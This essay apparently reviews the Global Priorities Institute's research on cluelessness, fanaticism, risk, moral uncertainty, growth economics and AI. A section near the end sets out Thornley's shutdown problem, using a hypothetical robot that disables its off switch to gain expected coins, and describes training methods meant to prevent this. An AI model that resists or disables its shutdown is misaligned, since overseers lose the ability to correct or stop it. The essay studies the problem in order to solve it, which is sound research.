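Mogensen expects the same result for other leading health charities, and doubts that projects aimed directly at the far future are exempt, because there is so little evidence that they work. The argument therefore conflicts with strong longtermism, which requires some far-future projects to be clearly better than bednets.

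The conclusion depends on two conditions, and Mogensen proves neither. No accepted theory fixes how wide a range of probabilities a given body of evidence warrants, so the claim that ours is wide enough rests on intuition. The maximality rule also has awkward results. For example, if two bets on opposite outcomes each win $15 or lose $10, accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. Yet the rule permits someone whose probability for one outcome runs from 0.3 to 0.7 to refuse each bet in turn. Mogensen claims only that no rival rule is clearly better. Mogensen is still inclined to believe the usual effective altruist rankings, but lacks a decision theory that supports them without understating our uncertainty.

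*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) proposes, less drastically, that our credences are precise but fragile, so that a little more evidence could change them a lot. In the example, we could set p at 0.5, act because the expected gain is 10 lives, and expect to change our minds later. *Should you go with your best guess?* objects that someone with a fragile credence still has a credence, whereas a clueless person suspends judgement.

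I find a more damaging objection in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*.

Probabilities shade gradually from admissible to inadmissible, yet under maximality a single admissible probability function, however extreme, can stop an act from being obligatory. If we raise the lower limit for p from 0.4 to 0.46, the expected gain ranges between 2 and 30 lives and acting becomes obligatory, even though nothing in the evidence marks the point where the verdict changes.

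### Heuristics, robustness and the possibilities nobody has thought of

Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) criticize all these rules more harshly in *Heuristics for clueless agents*. They argue that if our uncertainty about the far future is as deep as it seems, a permissive rule allows us either to go to work or to spend the day poisoning pigeons. The conservative rule forbids nearly everything, and the Hurwicz rule makes our choices depend only on our most extreme hopes and fears.

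"Heuristics for Clueless Agents" proposes asking how we should decide instead of which option is right. On this approach, someone with a billion dollars to give away should build detailed models of long-run effects. Someone with $500 should hand the decision to a better-resourced organisation or use a rough model. Someone wondering whether to get up should think briefly about the day ahead and ignore effects in the distant future.

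Part of the justification is that careful thought costs time and effort. The rest comes from statistics, where a model's expected error has three parts:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

A model's bias is its tendency to err in one direction, and its variance is how much its predictions change when we fit it to new data. Adding the driver's weight to a model of how long cars last reduces bias slightly but may raise variance by more, which would make the predictions worse. Considering speculative guesses about the far future may make an everyday decision worse in the same way.

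This is convincing for getting out of bed but helps the billionaire less, because even a careful model may produce both positive and negative expected values. The billionaire then needs one of the rules that Thorstad and Mogensen reject. *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* raises the further doubt that our evidence for simple rules comes from local, short-term cases, and we need a reason to think it also applies to effects on the scale longtermists care about.

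*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) discusses a method that policy analysts at the RAND Corporation developed for decisions of this kind. The analysts simulate many futures and, following a norm called robust satisficing, look for a policy that does acceptably well in most of them. One such study compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, and a mixture of both under 1,611 combinations of assumptions.

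Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to voting to explain why they look for the policy that is most often acceptable rather than the one that is most often best. Each admissible probability function is a voter. Suppose 60% of voters favour a mixture of taxes and subsidies but split evenly between two versions of it, while the other 40% favour taxes alone. The tax-only policy wins if each voter votes only for a favourite, but a mixed policy can win if they vote for every policy they find acceptable.

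The method has to measure the share of probability functions on which an option is acceptable, and such a measure looks like a probability. If it is one, averaging over it gives a single precise probability. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the functions need not be rival candidates for the truth, though they are unsure how many readers this will persuade. The result also depends on the threshold for "acceptable". In the example with 10 and 100 lives, suppose that equal stretches of the range for p count equally. If "acceptable" means saving at least five lives in expectation, acting is acceptable on 62.5% of the range and abstaining on none of it. If it means only not losing lives in expectation, abstaining is acceptable on the whole range and acting on 75% of it.

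All these approaches start from a list of possible outcomes, and unawareness means that the list omits something relevant. Section 1.8 of the agenda covers this problem and includes the question of whether future ideas as transformative as evolution or computing would defeat our attempts to influence the far future. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the idea that a policy that copes with every future we can imagine is also more likely to avoid disaster in futures we cannot imagine, but they are unsure whether to endorse it. They also cite the philosopher Richard Bradley, who argued in 2017 that unawareness requires only trivial changes to the norms for rational belief at a given time.

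More recent discussion has come from outside GPI and is mostly informal. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal* argues that even Mogensen understates our uncertainty, because he omits considerations that nobody has discovered yet, any of which might overturn our priorities. If so, the range of admissible probabilities should be even wider, but nobody can say by how much.

### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

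Even someone with precise probabilities may hesitate to always maximize expected value. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas begin "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" (2024) with a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years and works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and makes winning it only 0.1% less likely, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is less than one in 10²¹, so the ticket-holder will almost certainly die that night.

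Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of risky choice has an unattractive implication, whether it accepts this result or avoids it. A reckless theory, such as expected value, ranks the last ticket above the certain year. A timid theory ranks some ticket below the one before it because the chance of winning is slightly lower, and would do so however large the new prize was. A third kind of theory ranks each ticket above the one before, but doesn't rank the last above the first. This violates transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

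Timidity, which looks like the mildest of these, follows from any theory that sets an upper limit on how good things can get. On such a theory, how much an extra benefit matters depends on how close the world already is to that limit, so our choices could depend on how well life is going in distant galaxies that we cannot affect.

Hayden Wilkinson accepts recklessness, under the name fanaticism, in "In Defence of Fanaticism" (2022). One of Wilkinson's arguments uses stochastic dominance. An option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. A bet that pays £10 if a fair coin lands heads dominates one that pays £9 if it lands tails, even though the second bet pays more on tails. Hardly anyone denies that a dominating option is better.

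Suppose we reject fanaticism and prefer a modest certain good to a tiny chance of any prize, however large. The total value of the world also depends on things we cannot change, such as how happy people were in the ancient Indus Valley. If we are uncertain enough about that, adding it to both options can make the long shot dominate, so we must rank the long shot higher. Yet if historians told us exactly how happy those people were, we would go back to preferring the certain good. Wilkinson thinks it absurd to hold a ranking that we already know we would reverse whatever the historians found.

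Jeffrey Sanford Russell, an outside author in GPI's series, shows in "On Two Arguments for Fanaticism" (2024) that the principle behind this complaint also counts against fanaticism. The principle is that if we would prefer A to B whatever we learned, we should prefer A now. Suppose two identical games have unlimited prizes, set so that a fanatic would give up any result of the first game to play the second, even for a small fee. The principle then requires the fanatic to prefer the second game minus the fee before either game starts, although it is plainly worse than the first.

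Russell found that restricting the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes makes the argument for fanaticism work again, but every consistent position that remains is very strange. Wilkinson defended the premises of a closely related argument against Russell in "Egyptology and Fanaticism" (2024). Fanaticism now has more support than its name suggests, but it is far from established.

Christian Tarsney's "Expected Value, to a Point" (2025) uses the same mathematics for a more moderate purpose. Between saving one life for certain and taking a 50% chance of saving three, neither option stochastically dominates, because the first is more likely to save at least one life and the second is more likely to save three. But the gamble can dominate once there is background uncertainty about lives gained or lost for unrelated reasons. It does so if that uncertainty is symmetrical around zero,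 with tails that shrink exponentially and an average deviation of ten lives. The gamble then gives a 56.5% chance of a total above zero, against 54.8% for the certain option, and a 43.5% chance of a total above three, against 40.9%. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must therefore choose the gamble, which has the higher expected value, however much they dislike risk.

Dominance does not, however, require us to take a long shot such as a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving ten trillion lives. The gamble has an expected value of ten lives, but it leaves the chance of a total above zero at about 50%, below the 54.8% for saving one life. Dominance would require us to take it only if the background uncertainty were more than about a trillion lives wide. Tarsney can therefore justify maximising expected value in ordinary decisions while permitting us to refuse extreme gambles. Which gambles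 we may refuse depends on how uncertain we are about the rest of the universe, and Wilkinson's argument works by making that uncertainty as wide as necessary.

### Risk aversion and making a difference

Some philosophers think we may give extra weight to bad possibilities even when no tiny probabilities are involved. On a theory that Lara Buchak developed, we start from the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. For a cautious person that function might be the square of the probability. Suppose humanity's survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 20. Its risk-weighted value is

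−100 + 200 × 0.6² = −28

so extinction comes out ahead. Richard Pettigrew's argument that risk-averse longtermists may have to favour hastening extinction works in this way.

The numbers are only illustrative, and the argument also needs a moral reason for caution. One proposed reason is respect for the people on whose behalf we take risks, which would require us to err on the side of caution when we do not know their attitudes to risk. In "Respect for Others' Risk Attitudes and the Long-Run Future" (2024), Mogensen objects that this ideal does not extend to future generations, because our choices affect who will exist and how many. Mogensen argues that no known way of combining people's interests both respects their attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it varies. This removes one reason for caution, but Pettigrew's conclusion is still available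 to anyone who thinks that caution about the total good is right in itself.

Greaves, Thomas, Mogensen and MacAskill identify a different mistake in "On the Desire to Make a Difference" (2024). Many donors want to be confident that they personally achieve something, which is not the same as wanting the world to be better. Suppose ten people will survive if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, but we can change this so that none survive on heads and eleven do on tails. The change is an improvement by stochastic dominance. But a cautious donor who looks only at the difference they make will refuse, because they face an even chance of causing ten deaths or saving eleven lives.

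The desire to be sure of making a difference has worse results when many people share it. Imagine 10,000 donors who can each either save one life for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving 200. If they all choose the certain option, they save 10,000 people. If they all gamble, they save about 20,000 on average and almost certainly more than 14,000. Greaves and her three co-authors show that a benevolent person should apply risk aversion to the state of the world and not to his or her own contribution. They do not show that all risk aversion is mistaken.

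### Uncertainty about morality itself

Someone may be sure of the facts and still not know which moral theory is true. MacAskill and Ord argue in "Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?" (2020) for treating this like any other uncertainty. We estimate how strongly each theory favours an option, weight the estimates by our credence in the theories, and choose the option with the highest average. This requires putting theories that may be very different on the same scale, and it lets theories with high stakes dominate the decision. Suppose we have 90% credence in a theory that favours helping people now, and 10% in one on which a pound spent on the far future does 1,000 times as much good. The weighted scores are 0.9 and 100, so the whole budget goes to the far future.

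In "A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty" (2023), Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt imagine that the theories negotiate, with bargaining power in proportion to our credence in them. If x is the share of the budget that goes to the far future, and both sides get nothing if the talks fail, a standard solution is to maximise

x^0.1 × (1 − x)^0.9

The answer is 10% of the budget, however high the stakes are on either theory. But this result depends on what we assume would happen if bargaining failed, and on whether the bargaining covers one decision or a lifetime of them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that maximising expected choice-worthiness is the better approach, even though it tends to favour the theory on which the stakes are higher.

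### Grades for themes 1.7, 1.8, 2.1 and 2.2

Staff worked on theme 1.7, though both main papers existed in some form before October 2020. The papers made the problem of high-stakes theories precise but did not solve it. The agenda also included the questions of whether civilisation will converge on the correct moral theory, and what to do if nobody has proposed that theory yet. It cited a manuscript by MacAskill, "Should we expect moral convergence?", but the Global Priorities Institute's final list does not include that title.

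The philosophical half of theme 1.8 also gets the top grade for attention. Complex cluelessness is now a well-defined problem with a known set of candidate rules, none of which is generally accepted. "Maximal Cluelessness" and "Heuristics for Clueless Agents" were both working papers before the 2020 agenda came out. Unawareness received much less attention, and no title on the list is clearly about the effect of future transformative ideas.

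Theme 2.1 produced the strongest results. Staff and outside authors proved that certain unwelcome consequences follow from accepting fanaticism and others from rejecting it, and Tarsney found a principled argument for maximizing expected value that does not extend to extreme gambles. It remains open which of these consequences we should accept and how risk-averse we should be. Some questions seem to have gone unanswered, including whether we should begin with a strong presumption against having an astronomically large impact.

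The institute produced hardly any work on Theme 2.2, which covered deference, philosophical arguments, and whether we should be as modest about unusual moral views as about unusual empirical ones. The closest papers on the list, by Vivalt and co-authors, study how policymakers revise their beliefs in response to evidence, not how far anyone ought to defer. The gap matters because, as Greaves and colleagues pointed out in support of the theme, research on global priorities, and especially on longtermism, relies heavily on philosophical arguments with counterintuitive conclusions.

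## Economics, and the unplanned work on AI

In the agenda, Greaves and colleagues set about as much work for economists as for philosophers, but the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) never had enough economists to do it. GPI employees wrote or co-wrote only 15 of the 43 economics entries on the institute's final list. Affiliates wrote or co-wrote another 21, and people with no post at GPI wrote the other seven. In December 2024 Vivalt described economics and psychology at GPI as "stubs" and said that most of the work it supported in those fields happened elsewhere. GPI supported that work with ideas, visits and discussion, not money.

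Vivalt defended this as a strategy. Academics who share an unusual interest tend to be scattered across universities, and postdocs leave, so most of the work in a successful field must eventually happen outside the institute that started it. In the year to late 2021, 61 outside economists attended the Global Priorities Institute's three workshops. Vivalt saw the spread of the research as a sign that the field had matured.

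That may be too generous to GPI, because affiliates did not need its help to start some of their best papers. Greaves and colleagues already cited 2020 drafts of three papers discussed below, on falling population, growth and risk, and growth under AI. On the other hand, some of the work labelled as affiliates' was done in-house. The list marks Philip Trammell as an affiliate, but Trammell helped write the agenda, and *GPI's research agenda*, the institute's web page introducing its papers, gives Trammell a GPI address. Counting Trammell's five entries as staff work would change the totals to 20 by staff and 16 by affiliates.

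### Growth with fewer people

One question under theme 1.6 was whether long-run growth requires a growing population. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and GPI affiliate, gave a stark answer in "The End of Economic Growth?" (2022). In Jones's model people produce ideas, and ideas raise productivity. In the simplest case, productivity grows at a rate g that is proportional to the number of people. If the population shrinks at a constant rate n, growth slows at that rate too, and all the growth still to come multiplies productivity by

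e^(g/n)

If ideas now raise productivity by 2% a year and the population falls by 1% a year, productivity will never exceed e², or about 7.4, times today's level, however long humanity lasts. It reaches 3.5 times today's level within the first century.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that ideas never get harder to find. If each time productivity doubles, the same number of people can raise it only an eighth as fast, the limit drops from 7.4 to about 1.9 times today's level.

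Jones calls this result the Empty Planet. Living standards stagnate while the population dwindles towards nothing. In the model, a society can escape by raising its birth rate, but if it waits too long, it ends up with an Empty Planet even under the best policy. In a 2022 paper, the affiliates Kevin Kuruc and Dean Spears and their co-authors argued that the tendency of children from large families to have large families themselves is not enough to solve the problem, though some people expect it to be. Jones mentions another way out, in which machines produce the ideas.

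### Does growth make extinction more likely?

In "Existential Risk and Growth" (2024), Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth may improve humanity's chances of survival, even though new technology can be dangerous. In their account, speeding up technology may raise the risk of a catastrophe in a given year but lower the risk that one ever happens.

This is partly because faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a 0.2% annual risk of destroying itself. The total risk is about 18% if the stage lasts 100 years, but under 10% if it lasts 50. The rest of the argument is about policy. As people get richer, an extra pound of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. Annual risk can then rise at first and later fall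 towards zero. Without that fall, catastrophe is practically certain in the end, however fast technology advances.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider an acceleration of all technology, so their result does not support speeding up one dangerous technology while safety research stays where it was. The first half of the argument also fails for dangers that come from the act of invention. If each of ten discoveries carries a 1% risk, making them sooner does not reduce the total risk. The second half assumes that society spends a sensible amount on safety, but the Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) describes preventing catastrophes as something that markets and governments probably undersupply.

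In "Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?", a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden found that in standard population models, other interventions are at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk. Longtermists single out extinction because its effects last, but in these models the other interventions also have large, lasting effects.

The simplest case is a population with constant birth and death rates. If a disaster kills 1% of people today, every later generation is also 1% smaller, so preventing it does as much good as cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. In a world of eight billion people, 1% is 80 million people. Saving that many with bednets, at $4,000 per life, would cost $320 billion, so reducing extinction risk is more cost-effective only if a percentage point costs less than that. A percentage point costs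 $1 trillion on Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety, the most cost-effective of their three examples.

This reverses the ranking in their table, but the reversal depends on the population model. Constant growth cannot continue for long on one planet. If resources eventually fix the size of the population, saving people with bednets today does not change its later size. Preventing extinction then regains its advantage over bednets, but not over measures that permanently raise the number of people the planet can support.

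### Donors who wait

Theme 2.3 included the question of whether a patient philanthropist should give now or invest and give later. Trammell's answer, in "Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity" (2024), depends on what other donors do. Impatient donors spend heavily on a cause in the near term, leaving little for later. A patient donor, who cares as much about people in 50 years as about people today, therefore does best to invest everything, often for a long time, and start spending when the others have run down their funds.

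£1 million invested at a 5% return becomes about £11.5 million in 50 years. Trammell found that a patient donor's advantage over spending at a compromise rate can grow without limit as that donor's share of the initial money shrinks. Rules that force charities to spend could therefore be costly for such a donor, since a fund that earns 5% and has to pay out 5% every year never grows.

The conclusion depends on the money staying safe and being controlled by people with the same values. Greaves and colleagues raised this concern under theme 1.5, asking when we should leave decisions to successors who may want different things.

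### Forecasting, and the project that left no paper

Much of the agenda depends on whether anyone can predict long-run effects. In a 2023 paper in the institute's working paper series, David Rhys Bernard, Jojo Lee and Victor Yaneng Wang tested one method, the surrogate index, which could spare governments from waiting ten years to learn whether a programme worked. Researchers use other data to estimate how short-term outcomes, such as school attendance or early income, predict the long-term outcome, then apply that relationship to the short-term results of an experiment.

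Bernard, Lee and Wang took nine randomised trials in development economics that had run long enough to measure long-term effects. They estimated each long-term effect as though only the short-term data existed, then compared the estimate with the measured effect. The estimates were too low on average, though more precise than those from the long-term data.

The method can underestimate a long-term gain when some of a programme's effects go unmeasured. Suppose a grant raises a family's income by $100 after two years, and other data suggest that $60 of such a gain usually remains after ten. The method predicts $60. If the grant also kept the children in school, and nobody measured that, the true gain may be $90. Because the direction of the error is known, a policymaker can treat the estimate as cautious. But "long-term" here means years or decades, so the test provides little evidence about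 effects over centuries.

GPI had planned much more. In its plans for 2022, it announced a project on long-run forecasting that could become one of its main areas of research, especially in economics. It planned to build a network of interested people and list forecasting questions that mattered to longtermists. No title on the final list appears to come from that project. In its 2024 economics agenda, GPI repeated three of the 2020 questions almost word for word, including how to reward people for accurate forecasts of events they will not live to see, and evidently regarded them as still open.

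### Institutions, hedging and altruism

GPI's philosophers did more work on institutions than its economists did. In "Longtermist Institutional Reform" (2020), Tyler John and MacAskill proposed ways to represent future people in government, such as citizens' assemblies with a mandate to consider their interests. GPI then ran a year-long pilot project on institutions. The project led Jacob Barrett and Loren Fryxell to start a paper on whether effective altruists are right to favour neglected problems, given that some political campaigns achieve little until many people join them. The final list has no joint paper by Barrett and Fryxell.

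The economists turned to how officials use evidence, a more tractable subject. Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that policymakers adjust their beliefs more after good news about a programme than after bad. Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell found that American officials' valuations of programmes vary too little with their impact, and that simple decision aids help. This work is valuable, but it hardly addresses the agenda's question of which political systems give most weight to the long run.

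No paper on the list is about mission hedging, such as an environmental charity buying oil shares. The 2024 economics agenda also omits it but keeps the broader question of how far donors should diversify. Lara Buchak, a philosopher outside the institute, addressed that question in "How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?" (2023), arguing that aversion to risk or to unknown probabilities can justify splitting donations.

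Theme 2.6, on modelling altruistic agents, did lead to a paper. In "Ethical Consumerism" (2024), Trammell studied an economy in which shoppers care about how much of each good society produces as well as what they consume. He showed that these shoppers generally should not ignore their own effect on prices, as economists usually assume a single shopper can, because even small price changes alter what everyone else buys.

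Luis Mota Freitas and Wilfredo Maldonado's work on coordination between donors examined quadratic funding, in which a central fund tops up donations so that each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project that a hundred people give £1 each receives £10,000, while a project that one person gives £100 receives only £100. In theory this funds public goods efficiently, but Mota Freitas and Maldonado found that when people are unsure of one another's preferences, it does so only under very special conditions.

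| Theme | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 Catastrophic risk (economics) | Mainly outsiders | Trammell and Aschenbrenner; one staff paper, with Eden |
| 1.5 Intergenerational governance | Staff | Philosophers did the work |
| 1.6 Growth, population, inequality | Mainly outsiders | Jones, Kuruc, Spears and other affiliates |
| 1.8 Forecasting (economics) | Hardly taken up | One staff paper, on short horizons |
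| 2.3 Timing and discounting | Mainly outsiders | Affiliates, chiefly Trammell |
| 2.4 Diversification and hedging | Hardly taken up | Buchak's paper; nothing on mission hedging |
| 2.5 Distributions of cost-effectiveness | Hardly taken up | Vivalt's 2020 paper, which predates Vivalt's time at GPI |
| 2.6 Modelling altruism | Hardly taken up | One paper by Trammell |
| 2.7 Altruistic coordination | Mainly outsiders | Affiliates, plus the staff paper on quadratic funding |
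| 2.8 Institutions | Staff | Mostly on how officials use evidence |

GPI also worked on animal welfare and effective giving, which fall outside these themes. Its closing statement lists both among the subjects of its papers, and the psychologist Lucius Caviola co-wrote a 2024 book on why people give ineffectively.

### What AI does to growth

The 2020 agenda has no heading for AI. Greaves and colleagues asked about it mainly under growth, and raised the possibility of sentient AI only in an appendix on animals. The final list contains 34 separate works under its headings for AI and digital minds. Employees contributed to 32 of them, and affiliates wrote the other two. The count is slightly high because it includes a paper on whether we live in a computer simulation.

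Both affiliate papers are on economics. "Economic Growth under Transformative AI", by Trammell and Anton Korinek, reviews how AI could end the long period of fairly steady growth in rich countries. One way is that AI might let capital replicate itself. Doubling the number of machines does not double output today, because people have to work with them, but it would if machines could do all the work. If machines produced half their own value each year, society reinvested 40% of the output, and 5% of the machines wore out annually, the economy would grow by 15% a year, while workers' share of income fell.

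AI might also do research, so that capital improves itself. Each machine would then produce more every year, and the growth rate would rise. Trammell and Korinek conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both. The main doubt is about bottlenecks. If AI does 90% of the work on a project instantly but people still have to do the rest at their old speed, the project goes only ten times faster.

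In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), Jones asked how much risk such growth would justify. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% annual risk of extinction. If each doubling of consumption is equally valuable to people, the best choice in the model is to use AI for about 40 years and then stop. Humanity has a two-thirds chance of surviving that long, and if it does, living standards are about 55 times higher. If the value of extra consumption fades faster, the best choice is to use AI for only a few years or not at all. The answer therefore depends mostly on η, which measures how fast that value fades in the Ramsey formula, and economists disagree about its size.

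### The singularity, with two more years of evidence

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad objects that good ideas get harder to find, that any step in the process which doesn't speed up will hold back the rest, and that hardware faces physical limits. Large increases in computing power have also often produced only modest gains in performance. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs much better evidence than its defenders have offered.

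More recent evidence comes from METR's "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. That acceleration is the first step in the process Thorstad was sceptical about.

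Other findings fit the idea of bottlenecks. Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code, because people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method to rival a recent human one. The models achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's gain.

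I think Thorstad's demand for evidence has lost some of its force since 2024, but the argument from diminishing returns has not. A single doubling of speed is compatible with both views, which differ on whether each gain will produce another at least as large.

### An AI that does not mind being switched off

Elliott Thornley worked on the more practical problem of designing an AI that pursues its goals competently but does not interfere with its own off switch. In "The Shutdown Problem" (2024), he proved three theorems suggesting that this is hard. They show that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to get the switch pressed or keep it from being pressed, even at a cost to themselves.

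A hypothetical robot collects 10 coins if someone switches it off at noon and 20 if it runs all day. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the robot can disable the switch for one coin. Leaving the switch alone gives it an expected 15 coins, while disabling it guarantees 19. A robot that simply maximises coins will disable the switch.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. For example, a coin-collecting robot trained this way prefers 20 coins to 19 over a full day, and 10 to 9 over a morning, but has no preference between any outcome that lasts a morning and any that lasts a full day. It would lose a coin by disabling its shutdown switch, whether it then ran for a morning or a full day, so it does not disable the switch.

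Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If the robot were exactly indifferent between a morning with 10 coins and a day with 20, adding one coin to either option would make it prefer that option and give it a reason to meddle. But someone with no preference between two careers may still have none after one offers an extra £100. Thornley proves that an agent that lacks preferences in this way, and meets some other conditions, will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for each length of time.

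Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly like this, by reducing the reward for repeatedly choosing the same running time. It is much harder to determine whether the method works on large models that plan and act in the real world.

### Surveys about digital minds

Caviola and the philosopher Bradford Saad studied what may happen if computers become capable of subjective experience. For "Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios" (2025), they surveyed 67 experts, including AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such digital minds are possible, a 65% chance that they will exist by 2100, and a 20% chance that they will exist by 2030. Many of the experts thought that within a decade of the first one, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as billions of people.

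A panel of 67 that includes specialists in digital minds may overrepresent people who take the idea seriously. But a larger survey by Noemi Dreksler, Caviola and others gave similar results for the long run. They asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public how likely it was that AI with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The researchers' median estimates were 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, and the public's were 30% and 60%. These figures are opinions that can't be checked, because there is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine.

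### Three agendas in place of one

By November 2024, the institute's research plan covered the work on AI that its staff were already doing. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) has four sections, including one on AI and one on mind and value that covers digital minds. Some of its headings on digital minds also appear in the institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda*, an undated draft. Longtermism, previously the framework for half the programme, became one view to examine within a section on the long-term future.

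The economics agenda has two new sections on AI. One covers growth, regulation and political power. The other is about how to design incentives for honesty, and compares AI to an employee whose interests may differ from the employer's, a problem economists have studied for decades. The institute's *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (2024) had no counterpart in 2020.

When the Global Priorities Institute announced the agendas, one reader questioned the choice of psychology. The reader argued that decisions about advanced technology depend heavily on institutions and politics, so psychologists should make up perhaps 5–20% of any effort to understand those decisions. The reader also thought effective altruists had been late to AI governance partly because they undervalued social sciences other than economics.

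Vivalt said the new topics came partly from GPI's recent hires in AI and psychology, who helped write the agendas. But Vivalt also said that the agendas were mainly for outside researchers and that GPI did not intend to pursue every topic itself. The commenter Vivalt was answering had read them as GPI's plans for its own work, which was understandable because the economics agenda describes its contents as the priorities of "the economics team at GPI".
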